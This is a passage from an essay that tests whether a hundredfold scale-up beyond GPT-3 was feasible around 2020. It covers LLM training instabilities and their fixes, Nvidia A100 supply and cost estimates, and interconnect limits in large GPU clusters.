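where d is the length of both lists. The softmax function turns these scores, the logits, into positive weights that add up to one. Suppose two tokens compete and their logits differ by 1. The better match gets 73 percent of the weight. Queries and keys each come from a weight matrix, so if both matrices double in size, the difference becomes 4 and the better match gets 98 percent. If they double again, the difference is 16 and the other token gets about one ten-millionth of the weight. The gradient that could correct the choice is proportional to p(1 − p),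 where p is the larger weight, and falls from about 0.2 to about 0.0000001. The head is then stuck.

Large logits can also overflow in FP16. In *NormFormer* (2021), a paper on extra normalisation steps, researchers took a 125-million-parameter model, about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, and raised its learning rate a little at every step until its loss exploded. They found that the products of queries and keys in the first layer had overflowed. With d = 64, a raw product of 100,000 is too large for FP16, although the final logit after dividing by 8 would be only 12,500. For its own trials, BigScience considered dividing the queries and the keys by √8 before multiplying them, which gives the same logit and avoids the overflow. This doesn't limit the growth itself, but QK normalisation does, by rescaling every query and key to a standard length before multiplying them.

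The second mechanism affects the model's output. The model gives each possible next token i a score yᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ)/Z, where Z = Σ exp(yⱼ)

Adding the same constant to every score changes the softmax normalizer Z but not the probabilities. The loss therefore does not stop all the scores from drifting together, and they can become very negative. This would not matter in exact arithmetic, but BF16 has only seven fraction bits. Between 64 and 128 it can store only multiples of 0.5, so scores of −100.1 and −100.2 both become −100. Google's remedy for PaLM, called z-loss, adds 0.0001·(log Z)² to the loss. This penalty is 1 when log Z is −100, which is large enough to pull the scores back, and negligible when log Z is −1.

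The third mechanism concerns v, the running average of squared gradients by whose square root Adam divides its updates:

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

β₂ determines how slowly v, the running average of squared gradients, changes. Suppose one parameter's gradient has been 0.001 for a long time and suddenly becomes 0.1. With the common default of β₂ = 0.999, v adjusts so slowly that Adam at first divides by a number too small for the new gradient. The table gives the size of the update as a multiple of the normal one, assuming the average of the gradient itself decays by the usual factor of 0.9 per step.

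| Steps after the jump | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 1.1 |

Within twelve steps, each update moves the parameter more than six times as far as it should. If this happens to a whole layer at once, the loss jumps. According to *COPUS*, a sudden increase in batch size can cause the same problem, because engineers usually raise the learning rate along with the batch size while Adam's average still reflects the old gradients.

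Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues, in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, tested this explanation on models that match images with captions. They measured how far the squared gradients exceeded Adam's running average of them. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came one to eight steps after that measure jumped in the layer that first processes the image. They estimated a 1 percent chance that a loss spike would follow such a jump by coincidence. Spikes became more common with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates. Lowering β₂ removed them, but setting it too low slowed learning, so the team preferred to reduce a layer's learning rate automatically whenever its squared gradients exceeded the average. In the example above, this would shrink the first oversized update from 3.3 times the normal size to about 0.1 times.

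A stale average cannot explain all of GLM-130B's loss spikes. Its engineers set β₂ to 0.95, a value that produces almost no oversized updates in the example, and the loss still spiked.

Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, looked at the gradient itself. A transformer layer adds its own contribution to its input, and the input that passes straight through is called the shortcut. The gradient travels backwards through every layer, and each half-layer can multiply its length by at most a certain factor. For the half that does not contain attention, the limit is roughly

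1 + (σ₁σ₂/σₓ)·(√h + √h₂)²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two weight matrices, σₓ is that of the shortcut, h is the model's width and h₂ the larger width inside the layer, normally 4h. The limit is low if the weights are small and the shortcut is large.

Common software satisfied only the first condition, because it initialised the embeddings at the same small scale as the weights. In a model of GPT-3's shape with that initialisation, σₓ in the first layers would be about 0.006 and the limit about 46. Multiplying the embeddings by √h, which the original transformer did and later software left out, raises σₓ to 0.63 and lowers the limit to about 1.4. With small embeddings, the limit also grows with the width of the model, which fits reports that larger models were less stable. However, this is only an upper limit, and actual gradients may be well below it.

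Takase and colleagues then trained models of 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters in four ways. The loss spiked with the standard setup and with GLM-130B's method of shrinking the embedding gradient. Normalising or enlarging the embeddings prevented the spikes. Their models used a more common layer design than GLM-130B's, so the experiment does not show that shrinking the gradient failed for GLM-130B. DeepNorm, which GLM-130B used, also produces a large shortcut and small additions to it, and may have helped prevent spikes in that model.

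At 13 billion parameters, the team compared the standard setup with one that used enlarged embeddings. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the standard model's loss began to rise at about step 10,000 and the run had to stop, while the modified model trained normally. At 0.0001, both models trained normally and performed about equally well, but worse than the modified model at the higher rate. An engineer without the fix could therefore still train the model by lowering the learning rate, but the model would be somewhat weaker.

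### Reproducing the failures in small models

Meta's engineers found many of OPT-175B's problems hard to reproduce on smaller systems. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could reproduce the same faults in small models, mainly by raising the learning rate instead of the model's size.

The Google DeepMind researchers trained each model for 100,000 steps at up to seven peak learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3. They then calculated learning-rate sensitivity, the average gap between the loss at each rate and the best loss at any rate, capping the loss of a failed run at that of an untrained model. High sensitivity means that engineers have to choose the learning rate carefully.

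"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" reproduced two slow divergences from earlier large runs, the growth of attention logits and the drift of output logits. Without QK normalisation, larger models failed at lower learning rates. With it, a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained at a learning rate of 0.3. The output logits drifted towards the end of training in models without weight decay, and z-loss fixed this. Both remedies had already been used on very large models, and they worked on small ones too.

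In the researchers' runs, every model whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the logits of smaller models early in training and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed that value at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained it, it diverged. They found a new problem in the same way. Gradients shrink as models and learning rates grow, and eventually become as small as 10⁻⁸, the constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. The constant then makes the updates too small. Lowering it to 10⁻¹⁵ fixed the problem in the 4.8-billion-parameter model.

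These results weaken the argument that engineers can learn how to train models of a given size only by training at that size. However, the largest model was about a thirty-sixth of GPT-3's size, and sensitivity to the learning rate rose with scale even with QK normalisation. Wortsman and colleagues also did not try to reproduce fast loss spikes.

One theory attributes fast spikes to the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the slope changes as a parameter moves. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, a step of gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is above 2, each step lands further away on the opposite side and the loss climbs. In experiments, training tends to increase the curvature until ηλ reaches 2. A spike then moves the parameters to a flatter region, where training continues.

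*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) demonstrates overshoot with only two parameters and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The loss is lowest along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, where its curvature is w₁² + w₂². At (4, ¼) the curvature is about 16, and a learning rate above about 0.12 makes the loss spike. At (1, 1) the curvature is 2, and training is stable at rates up to 1. The paper lists as an open problem whether this kind of overshoot causes the loss spikes in large language models.

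### Stability since 2024

Later projects still had loss spikes but usually had more remedies to try. Will Merrill of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, examined saved checkpoints of the institute's 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, which had been unstable. In *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, Merrill (2024) found that activations shrank during training, most of all in the early layers, while about ten entries in the embedding layer grew far larger than the rest. The shrinking fits Takase's account of small shortcuts. Merrill did not test a fix, so the link to the instability remains a conjecture.

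Marin, an open project to train language models in public, ran a more direct test in 2025. The loss of its 32-billion-parameter model spiked repeatedly and recovered each time, until one spike left it higher. The engineers saw unusually large updates before the spikes, as Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues had. Limiting the size of the updates, clipping gradients more tightly and skipping the bad steps made little difference. The engineers then added QK normalisation mid-run and warmed the learning rate up again. The model caught up within about 6.5 billion tokens, or some 200 steps, and the spikes stopped.

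Marin's engineers had left out QK normalisation because their trials at 22 billion and 70 billion parameters had gone smoothly, but training was unstable at an intermediate size. Meta's 66-billion-parameter model was likewise less stable than its 175-billion-parameter one, so a smooth trial at one size is weak evidence that training will be stable at another.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI built a similar limit into the optimizer it used to train Kimi K2, its large 2025 model. The optimizer, MuonClip, combines Muon, which adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole, with a rule called QK-Clip. When an attention head's largest logit exceeds a threshold, the rule scales down the query and key matrices to bring it back to the threshold. With a threshold of 100, for example, a logit of 400 would require halving both matrices. The rule exists because growing logits can destabilise training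 with Muon, according to *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026). That paper also measured logits of about 4,800 in a finished 7-billion-parameter model that works normally, so Moonshot's threshold of 100 is a cautious limit rather than a point at which models fail.

MuonClip does not remove every instability. In *Musec* (2026), which proposes a rival method, small models trained with MuonClip at a high learning rate did better than with plain Muon but still oscillated. *EnergyCal* (2026) studies spikes that Muon-type optimizers produce in sparse models. *GradientStabilizer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping each gradient's direction but replacing its length with an estimate from recent steps, so that one extreme batch cannot cause an oversized update.

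Some of the earlier instability has returned with lower-precision number formats. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (Anand and Su, 2025) reports on nearly a thousand small language models trained in formats of around eight bits, in which blocks of 32 numbers share a scale factor. Every combination of formats eventually became unstable, especially in larger models that trained for longer. One cause was that certain weights in the normalisation layers cluster tightly around 1, so a whole block could round to a single value, erasing the differences between its weights.

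The researchers then tried to rescue a simplified test network that always failed around step 5,100. Switching it to 32-bit arithmetic at step 4,500 prevented the failure, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it. An engineer who returns to a checkpoint just before a spike may likewise return to a model that is already damaged. Keeping the activations in BF16 and only the weights in eight bits gave stable training with results close to full BF16. The researchers' largest run used about 6,000 times less compute than GPT-3. However, *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that, after a change of activation function, matched BF16 in an 8-bit format with up to 34 percent higher throughput.

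BF16 can also cause loss spikes in long runs. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) distinguishes the event that triggers a spike from the slow change that makes a model vulnerable, and describes "time-bomb" spikes when all the arithmetic runs in BF16. Rounding errors grow with the logits, and one published remedy only delayed the spike. BLOOM's engineers did the softmax and gradient summation in 32 bits, which may be part of why BF16 worked so well for them.

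Loss spikes also persist in large models. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open model unrelated to Kimi K2, reports that most of its spikes came in the first 40 percent of training and that the team abandoned several diverging branches. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the same team, reports spikes late in training in a family whose largest model has 375 billion parameters. The team was still restarting runs and rolling back to checkpoints, four years after PaLM. It suggests that the learning rate may explain the difference in timing, since K2-V2's fell throughout the run and K2-Horizon's mostly stayed at its peak.

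### What instability cost, and whom

The instabilities of 2021 and 2022 look much more like separate, fixable faults than a fundamental limit on scale. Oversized initial weights, overflowing attention scores and stale optimizer averages each have a known cause and a simple fix, and the fixes generally worked across model sizes. BigScience took the final setting for the size of its initial weights from the team that had trained the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model, and it worked at 176 billion parameters. QK normalisation has worked in models from a few million parameters to Marin's 32 billion.

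The idea of a wall is still partly right. With settings held fixed, larger models usually fail at lower learning rates, which contradicts Gwern's claim that larger networks train more stably, at least for training itself. A developer who skipped several sizes would have faced several faults at once, and in 2021 would have had to diagnose them without the explanations that researchers published over the next three years. The records from that period also cover models only up to 540 billion parameters, so we can't tell from them what problems a run with 100 times GPT-3's compute would have had.

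Instability did little to weaken the claim that larger models were affordable. PaLM's rollbacks probably wasted a few percent of the run, and the GLM team's final run lost less than a quarter of its time to all causes combined. The failed trials used more compute, but a trial that collapses within a few thousand steps uses only a small fraction of what a full run needs.

The overhang argument's claim about timing held up less well. BigScience spent at least several weeks on unstable trials, and the GLM team spent months, both on models smaller than GPT-3. For a newcomer, delays of this length are a large part of any forecast measured in months, but they are a small part of the two years between GPT-3 and the open models of 2022.

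The filter view gains the most support from these records, because they allow a comparison between newcomers and an experienced laboratory, which OpenAI's silence about GPT-3 had prevented. Google went from a 62-billion-parameter test model to 540 billion parameters and lost perhaps 2 to 5 percent of its steps to spikes, while BigScience and the GLM team struggled to get models a quarter of that size or smaller through early training. Experience was not the only difference, because Google trained in BF16 on its own TPU chips and the two newcomers had started with FP16. But choosing the format also took know-how, as Meta's oversight had shown.

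## Whether enough accelerators could be had

A team that knew how to split a model across accelerators and keep its training stable still had to get enough of them. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones estimated that GPT-3's chips amounted to about 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, and warned that several companies scaling up a hundredfold could exhaust the supply. Nvidia publishes its sales every quarter, so his estimate can be checked against them.

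### The chip count for a hundredfold run

A run with 100 times GPT-3's compute takes 3.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The A100 was the best GPU that Nvidia sold from mid-2020, and Meta got at most 147 trillion operations per second from each one while training OPT-175B. For a run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the count is

3.14 × 10²⁵ ÷ (147 × 10¹² × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 27,500 A100s

This figure is too low, because Meta's speed counts the recomputation of activations and OpenAI's total for GPT-3 does not. Counting recomputation in both raises the figure to about 37,000. Using the higher speed that Narayanan and colleagues measured, 163 trillion, would lower it to about 33,000.

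Lost time matters more. OPT-175B lost somewhere between a third and nearly half of its elapsed time, and a first attempt at a far larger size could easily do worse. If half the time goes to crashes, restarts and discarded steps, the run needs twice as many chips to finish in the same 90 days:

| | No time lost | Half the time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Without recomputation | 27,500 | 55,000 |
| With recomputation | 37,000 | 73,000 |

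The second row is fairer. Even the 73,000 figure depends on the assumption that each chip would run as fast in a cluster of tens of thousands as in Meta's cluster of about a thousand, which nobody had shown.

On Jones's figures, a three-month run would have taken 200,000 V100s. He assumed 30 trillion operations per second from each, but Meta got nearly five times that from the A100, which Nvidia had announced two months before his post. A developer could also have spread the run over a year, using only 9,000 to 18,000 A100s, but the model would then not have been ready within months.

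### What Nvidia was selling

NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2020), a filing for investors, gives data-centre revenue for the quarters on either side of GPT-3's announcement. The company's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2021 Results* and *Form 8-K* (2022) continue the series. The last column compares Jones's figure of $5 million for GPT-3's chips with each quarter's revenue.

| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue | $5 million as a share |
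|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $655 million | 0.76% |
| April 2020 | $1,141 million | 0.44% |
| July 2020 | $1,752 million | 0.29% |
| October 2020 | $1,900 million | 0.26% |
| January 2021 | $1,903 million | 0.26% |
| January 2022 | $3,263 million | 0.15% |

Jones's figure of 1 percent implies quarterly sales of $500 million, closer to the 2019 level than the 2020 level. He therefore understated the supply by a factor of two or more.

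Part of the rise in 2020, however, came from network equipment. Nvidia completed its purchase of Mellanox, which makes such equipment, on 27 April 2020, and Mellanox supplied just over 30 percent of data-centre revenue in the next quarter. Without Mellanox, data-centre revenue for the quarter to July was about $1.2 billion, which is growth of about 6 percent on the previous quarter instead of the 54 percent that Nvidia reported. That agrees with Jones's view that production would be hard to raise within months, although weak growth in sales could also mean that customers wanted no more.

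Comparing revenue with a chip count requires a price per chip. Jones used $10,000 for a V100, which is a reasonable lower figure for an A100. An upper figure is about $25,000, based on the $199,000 that Nvidia listed for its eight-GPU A100 server at launch. This includes each GPU's share of the rest of the server.

| A100s | Cost at $10,000 each | Share of one quarter's $1.2 billion | Cost at $25,000 each | Share of one quarter's $1.2 billion |
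|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37,000 | $0.37 billion | 31% | $0.9 billion | 76% |
| 73,000 | $0.73 billion | 60% | $1.8 billion | 150% |

A single hundredfold run would therefore have taken between a third and one and a half times Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. These figures make the supply look larger than it was, because data-centre revenue also includes V100s, cheaper cards for running finished models, and other products.

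The number of A100s that Nvidia sold is not public, but it can be roughly estimated from revenue. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Closes Out Q4 & FY2021 With Another Round of Record Earnings*, data-centre revenue without Mellanox grew by almost 70 percent in the year to January 2021, and the A100 drove the vast majority of that growth. The increase was about $2 billion, from $3 billion to $5 billion. If A100s made up nearly all of that increase, Nvidia sold roughly 80,000 to 200,000 of them, depending on the price. The true number was probably higher, since some customers must have bought A100s in place of V100s. One company's hundredfold run would still have used much of the first year's output.

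Four such companies would have needed up to 292,000 A100s. At $25,000 each, the chips would have cost $7.3 billion, more than Nvidia's data-centre computing business earned that year. At the lower chip count and price, four runs would have cost $1.5 billion, about 30 percent of what that business earned. Jones's warning about several companies would therefore have been sound if they had all ordered within the same few months, but doubtful if they had spread their orders over two years.

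Google, one of the companies he named, has its own TPU chips built to order, so it could train a very large model without buying A100s. It did depend on some of the same outside chip factories as Nvidia.

### What held production down

Nvidia owns no chip factories. Its annual report for the year to January 2022 lists its suppliers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung produce the wafers, the discs of silicon that carry the chips. Subcontractors such as Amkor assemble, package and test them. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix supply memory, and three more firms supply the substrates, the small boards on which chips sit. A shortage at any of these stages limits the number of finished GPUs.

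Wafer capacity was probably not the tightest constraint on A100 supply. The chip measures 826 square millimetres, so about 60 fit on one wafer. A run with 73,000 chips would need about 1,200 wafers, or fewer than 2,000 if a third of the chips were defective. TSMC made the A100 on its 7-nanometre process, which it also used for phone processors of about 100 square millimetres. The silicon in 73,000 A100s would have made about 600,000 of those processors, which is as many as phone makers buy in a few days.

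Packaging was harder to expand. An A100 is a GPU and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory mounted side by side on a slice of silicon that connects them. Few factories could do this assembly, and demand for it had been small before 2020. A wafer on an advanced process also spends roughly three months in the factory before packaging and testing begin. If an order placed in June 2020 exceeded Nvidia's plans, the extra chips could hardly have arrived before the autumn.

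From late 2020 a general chip shortage made this worse. NVIDIA reported early in 2021 that strong demand had limited capacity and components throughout its supply chain, "particularly in Gaming". A year later it wrote that demand had exceeded supply in several areas. It had placed non-cancellable orders further ahead than its usual lead times required, and had paid premiums and deposits to secure capacity. Its purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $2.54 billion to $9.00 billion in the year to January 2022, which it attributed to longer lead times.

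The shortage that made the news was of gaming cards, a partly separate product line. Samsung made the wafers for Nvidia's RTX 30 gaming cards and TSMC made those for the A100, so the two didn't compete for the same production lines, though they shared some suppliers of other parts. Gamers stuck at home bought more gaming cards, and cryptocurrency miners bought an amount that Nvidia said it could not measure, but neither group had much use for an A100.

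Data-centre chips sold in growing numbers throughout the period. Nvidia reported double-digit growth in data-centre computing products in the quarter to January 2021, although a fall in Mellanox sales cancelled it out in the total. Nvidia wrote in its *2023 Annual Report* (2023) that its supply chain "swung from severe shortage to excess" in 2022. Yet its data-centre revenue rose from $10.6 billion to $15.0 billion in the year to January 2023 (NVIDIA, 2023). Total revenue stayed at $27 billion, so sales of everything else fell by more than a quarter. The empty shelves of 2021 are the wrong evidence for a shortage of training chips, at least for most of that year.

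The distinction also matters for Jones's cheapest estimate, which relied on gaming cards. A hundredfold run over 90 days would take about 32,000 RTX 2080 Ti cards at their rated peak speed, or about 65,000 at half that speed. The 65,000 cards would cost $65 million, equal to 4 percent of Nvidia's gaming revenue in one quarter of 2020. Enough cards existed, but they have only 11 gigabytes of memory and no links fast enough for this work, and the licence for Nvidia's gaming software forbids most uses in a data centre.

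### The clusters that existed

A company might have used an existing machine before ordering new chips. The table shows how long the largest known clusters would have needed for a hundredfold run with no time lost. The times are based on 30 trillion operations per second for a V100, as Jones assumed, and 147 trillion for an A100, which is Meta's figure and counts recomputation. The speed for a TPU v4 is about 127 trillion, which Google reported for PaLM.

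| Cluster | Chips | Time for a hundredfold run |
|---|---|---|
| Summit, a US national supercomputer (2018) | 27,648 V100s | 14 months |
| Microsoft's machine for OpenAI (2020) | 10,000 GPUs, taken as V100s | 3.3 years |
| Nvidia's Selene (mid-2020) | 2,240 A100s | 4 years |
| One Google TPU v4 pod (2021) | 4,096 TPUs | 1.9 years |
| Meta's research cluster (January 2022) | 6,080 A100s | 1.5 years |
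| The same cluster as planned for mid-2022 | 16,000 A100s | 7 months |
| Google's eight-pod site in Oklahoma (2022) | 32,768 TPUs | 3 months |

No machine in 2020 could have finished the training run within months. OpenAI had access to one of the largest AI clusters in the world, and the run would have taken more than three years on it.

Summit came closest, but it belongs to the US Department of Energy, which shares it among many scientific projects, and its V100s have only 16 gigabytes of memory each. BigScience later received the use of 384 A100s on a French national supercomputer to train BLOOM, about a hundredth of the smaller count for a hundredfold run. National laboratories had a good deal of hardware in these years. NVIDIA reported in August 2020 that its products powered eight of the world's ten fastest supercomputers. But reserving most of such a machine for a year for one language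 model would have been as much a political decision as a technical one.

Meta's research cluster gives some idea of how fast a determined buyer could get accelerators. Meta announced it in January 2022 with 6,080 A100s and planned to add about 10,000 more within months. Its engineers complained that the pandemic and a wafer shortage had made it hard to get GPUs, optical parts and even building materials, but they had still obtained six times as many A100s as the OPT-175B team was using at almost the same time.

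By 2022 Google could have attempted a hundredfold run on chips it already owned. The Oklahoma site was one location, and Google had said in May 2021 that it would soon have dozens of TPU v4 pods. It trained PaLM on 6,144 chips, fewer than two pods, and a lack of chips can't explain why it didn't use more. Many of the others were serving Google's products or its cloud customers, though, and a run across eight pods would have had to send data between pods over slower links than those inside them.

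### Why renting did not remove the limit

In principle, a developer could have rented chips by the hour. Google Cloud offered the A100 just over a month after its introduction, and the price would not have been prohibitive. A hundredfold run needs about 80 million A100-hours. At the $2.44 per GPU-hour implied by Meta's logbook, that would cost $190 million, or $390 million if half the time is lost.

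Cloud companies could only rent out chips they had bought, and they bought from Nvidia, like everybody else. According to CRN's *Nvidia Data Center Sales Soar As Hyperscalers Adopt A100 GPU*, Nvidia credited the A100's early success to strong adoption by the largest cloud companies. Customers who rented therefore relied on chips that these companies had managed to order and also wanted for their own products.

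A very large training run also needs tens of thousands of chips in one building, with fast links between them, for months without interruption. Cloud companies spread their chips over many regions so that customers everywhere get quick responses, and most customers rent a few at a time. No cloud company kept tens of thousands idle in one place, so one would have had to build a new cluster for the customer, as Microsoft had done for OpenAI. At $2.44 an hour, a 90-day rental would bring in about $5,300 per chip, against a purchase price of $10,000 to $25,000. The company would have had to believe that somebody else would rent the cluster afterwards, which was far from obvious in 2020.

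A large cloud company that trains its own model does not need to find a tenant for the chips afterwards, because it can use them itself. This favoured Microsoft, Google and Amazon over everyone else, including well-funded laboratories without a data-centre business.

### How fast supply grew

NVIDIA's data-centre revenue nearly tripled between the quarter to April 2020 and the quarter to January 2022, with part of the increase coming from Mellanox. In the quarter to July 2026, it was $89.0 billion, 51 times the figure for the same quarter of 2020. A current GPU costs more than an A100 did, but it also does far more work, so the supply of computation has probably grown faster than revenue.

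Clusters also grew, though the largest in 2022 were not much larger than OpenAI's in 2020. ByteDance used 12,288 GPUs for the run that Jiang and colleagues describe, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed about 100,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 GPUs at a single site in Memphis. xAI said that this took 122 days and that it doubled the number in another 92. By 2026 researchers were publishing fault-tolerance methods for runs on 100,000 GPUs.

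The Memphis cluster shows that one buyer could obtain far more than 73,000 chips within months once Nvidia was making them in large numbers. It is weak evidence of what Nvidia could have delivered in 2020, when its data-centre business was a small fraction of its later size.

### Blocked, delayed or untested

There is no public evidence that anyone tried to order 37,000 or more A100s for a single training run in 2020, so the effect of supply on such an order can only be estimated.

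Suppose a buyer in June 2020 had secured 25% of Nvidia's data-centre computing sales, or about $300 million per quarter. At the low end (37,000 chips at $10,000 each), it would have had its cluster in a little under four months. At the high end (73,000 chips at $25,000 each), it would have waited about a year and a half, or somewhat less because sales were growing. Nvidia might have refused to sell so much to one customer, which would have lengthened the wait. It might also have raised production, since an order worth $1 billion or more would have been firm enough demand to justify booking extra capacity.

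Nvidia's dealings with its suppliers suggest that an increase of this size was feasible. The company's gross margin was about two thirds of revenue, so a $1.8 billion order would have required roughly $0.6 billion of wafers, memory and assembly. Its commitments to suppliers rose by $0.5 billion in the quarter to October 2020, from $2.04 billion to $2.57 billion, without any such order. Those commitments do not show how much suppliers could deliver, and an increase concentrated in the A100 would have strained packaging much more than the company-wide figures suggest. Still, the extra purchases would have been comparable to an increase Nvidia was already making.

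Limited supply would therefore probably have delayed a hundredfold run in 2020 by a few months to a year and a half, but not prevented it. For a single buyer, that delay would have used up much of the 18 months that Jones later gave as the outer limit of his forecast, before training began. For several buyers at once, the forecast fails on supply alone, unless one of them is Google. The claim that the run was affordable still holds, since even $1.8 billion is less than 5 percent of what one of Jones's three companies spent in a year on research and capital equipment combined.

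Supply had its largest effect on who could attempt very large training runs. A company with its own chip design or a cloud business could expect to get a cluster, while a university, a start-up or a government laboratory would have had to wait behind other buyers. Between 2020 and 2022, limited supply probably excluded more organisations than the difficulty of training did, because a newcomer could learn from published code how to split a model but would still have had to obtain 37,000 A100s.

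## Linking thousands of chips and keeping them running

In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones called networking 500 V100s one challenge and networking 500,000 "another entirely". Chips that share a model spend part of every step exchanging results, so slow links leave them idle. In a synchronous run, one failed chip also holds up all the others until somebody replaces it. Money and careful design could solve the problem of links, at least up to tens of thousands of chips. Failures were harder to deal with because larger runs have more of them, and past a certain point adding chips makes a run slower.

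### Three speeds of link

A GPU exchanges data with its own memory, with the other GPUs in its server, and with GPUs in other servers. Inside a server, GPUs use NVLink, Nvidia's own connection. Between servers, data travel through cables and switches that use either InfiniBand, a standard from supercomputing, or Ethernet, the standard in ordinary data centres. The table gives the rated speeds per GPU in Nvidia's eight-GPU servers, in gigabytes per second. The last two rows count one direction only.

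| Link | V100 server | A100 server |
|---|---|---|
| GPU to its own memory | 900 | about 2,000 |
| GPU to other GPUs in the server (NVLink) | 150 | 300 |
| GPU to other servers (InfiniBand) | 6 | 25 |

The V100 server had four network cards of 100 gigabits per second, so two GPUs shared each card. The A100 servers that Narayanan and colleagues used had eight cards of 200 gigabits per second, one per GPU. Microsoft reported 400 gigabits per second per server for the machine it built for OpenAI, which is the same bandwidth per GPU as in the V100 server if Microsoft's servers also held eight GPUs. A V100's bandwidth to GPUs in other servers was 24 times lower than to GPUs in its own server, and an A100's was 12 times lower.

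Distance also adds delay, no matter how fast the link is. Meta's engineers give figures for this in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. A message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same zone of a building, 15 times as long to reach another zone, and 30 times as long to reach another building as it does to travel within a rack.

### What can cross the network

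When eight A100s share GPT-3 by tensor parallelism, each sends 350 megabytes per layer for each sequence, which takes 1.2 milliseconds over NVLink and 14 milliseconds through its network card. Computing the layer takes about 20 milliseconds at the 140 trillion operations per second that Narayanan and colleagues measured. Communication therefore adds about 6 percent to the computing time over NVLink and would add 70 percent over the network, unless the software can compute and send at the same time. The model also needs four exchanges per layer, or 384 one after another, so delays add up.

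Pipeline traffic is much lighter. For each sequence, a chip with eight layers does 160 milliseconds of arithmetic, then passes on 50 megabytes, which takes 2 milliseconds through one network card.

Data parallelism moves the most data at once, but only once per step. Suppose 16 copies of GPT-3 train on 1,536 A100s, so that each copy occupies 96 GPUs and each GPU holds 1.8 billion gradients, or 3.65 gigabytes in 16-bit format. The usual method arranges the 16 GPUs that hold the same slice of the model in a ring and cuts their gradients into 16 pieces. The pieces travel round the ring once while each GPU adds its own numbers, and then once more to deliver the totals. If G is the size of the gradients on one GPU and d the number of copies, each GPU sends

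2·G·(d − 1)/d = 2 × 3.65 × 15/16 ≈ 6.8 gigabytes

The exchange takes about 0.27 seconds on an A100's network card and about 1.1 seconds on a V100's share of a card. The whole step takes about 20 seconds on the A100s, so the exchange accounts for little more than 1 percent of that time.

With 1,000 copies, the formula gives 7.3 gigabytes, which takes 0.29 seconds to send. The amount of data each chip sends hardly depends on the number of chips, which makes Jones's worry about bandwidth much weaker.

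The same arithmetic explains why stage 3 of ZeRO, used alone, got no faster between 768 and 1,536 GPUs. Every GPU had to fetch the whole model's weights twice per step and send its gradients once, a total of about 1,050 gigabytes. That takes 42 seconds at the network cards' rated speed. The measured throughputs imply steps of about 65 seconds on both clusters, so the network was evidently the bottleneck.

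Adding copies of the model brings a different problem, because engineers can't enlarge the batch indefinitely. Once the batch stops growing, each added copy means less text per copy at each step, but every copy still exchanges the same amount of gradient data. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on a 175-billion-parameter model with a fixed batch of 6,144 sequences. Their software, MegaScale, ran at 59.1 percent of peak on 3,072 GPUs and 55.2 percent on 12,288, while Nvidia's Megatron-LM fell from 48.7 to 41.2 percent. Four times as many chips therefore made MegaScale about 3.7 times as fast, enough to process GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens in 1.75 days if nothing failed. The team ran these benchmarks separately from its long production run.

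### Building the network

Large clusters usually connect their servers through a tree of switches, with enough cable at every level for all the chips to send at full speed. Narayanan and colleagues' machine had three levels and 850 switches. ByteDance also used three levels, with 64-port switches, and connected half of each switch's ports to the level below and half to the level above.

Such a tree can serve at most k³/4 end points with three levels of k-port switches. Nvidia's 200-gigabit InfiniBand switches of 2020 had 40 ports, which gives a limit of 16,000, too few to connect the 27,500 A100s of a hundredfold run at full speed. A buyer could have added a fourth level, accepted less bandwidth near the top, or built a separate tree for each of a server's eight network cards. Each option would have needed designing and testing at a size that few people had tried.

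Meta's cluster of about 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings, and Meta accepted lower bandwidth between its zones. The GPUs in one zone can together produce 2.8 times as much traffic as the links to other zones can carry. Engineers therefore keep each copy of the model inside one building and send only gradients between buildings.

Jiang and colleagues describe network problems that a bandwidth calculation would miss. Ethernet switches use a formula to choose among equally good paths, so two heavy streams can end up on one cable while another sits empty. The team reduced such collisions by connecting each server's eight network cards to eight different switches and placing the busiest servers under the same switches. Some network cards also disconnected for a few seconds, losing every packet in transit, and the communication software gave up before they reconnected. The engineers lengthened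 the software's time limit and traced the fault to poor connections between cards, cables and switches.

Time was the more serious obstacle for Jones's forecast. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) describes two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s between them. The designers chose mature, standard parts to avoid needing a custom data centre, and credit this with cutting the time to bring the clusters into service to "only 1.5 years". A company that already had a big cluster would not have faced this wait, but in 2020 nobody had one of the size Jones had in mind.

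### How often a large run stops

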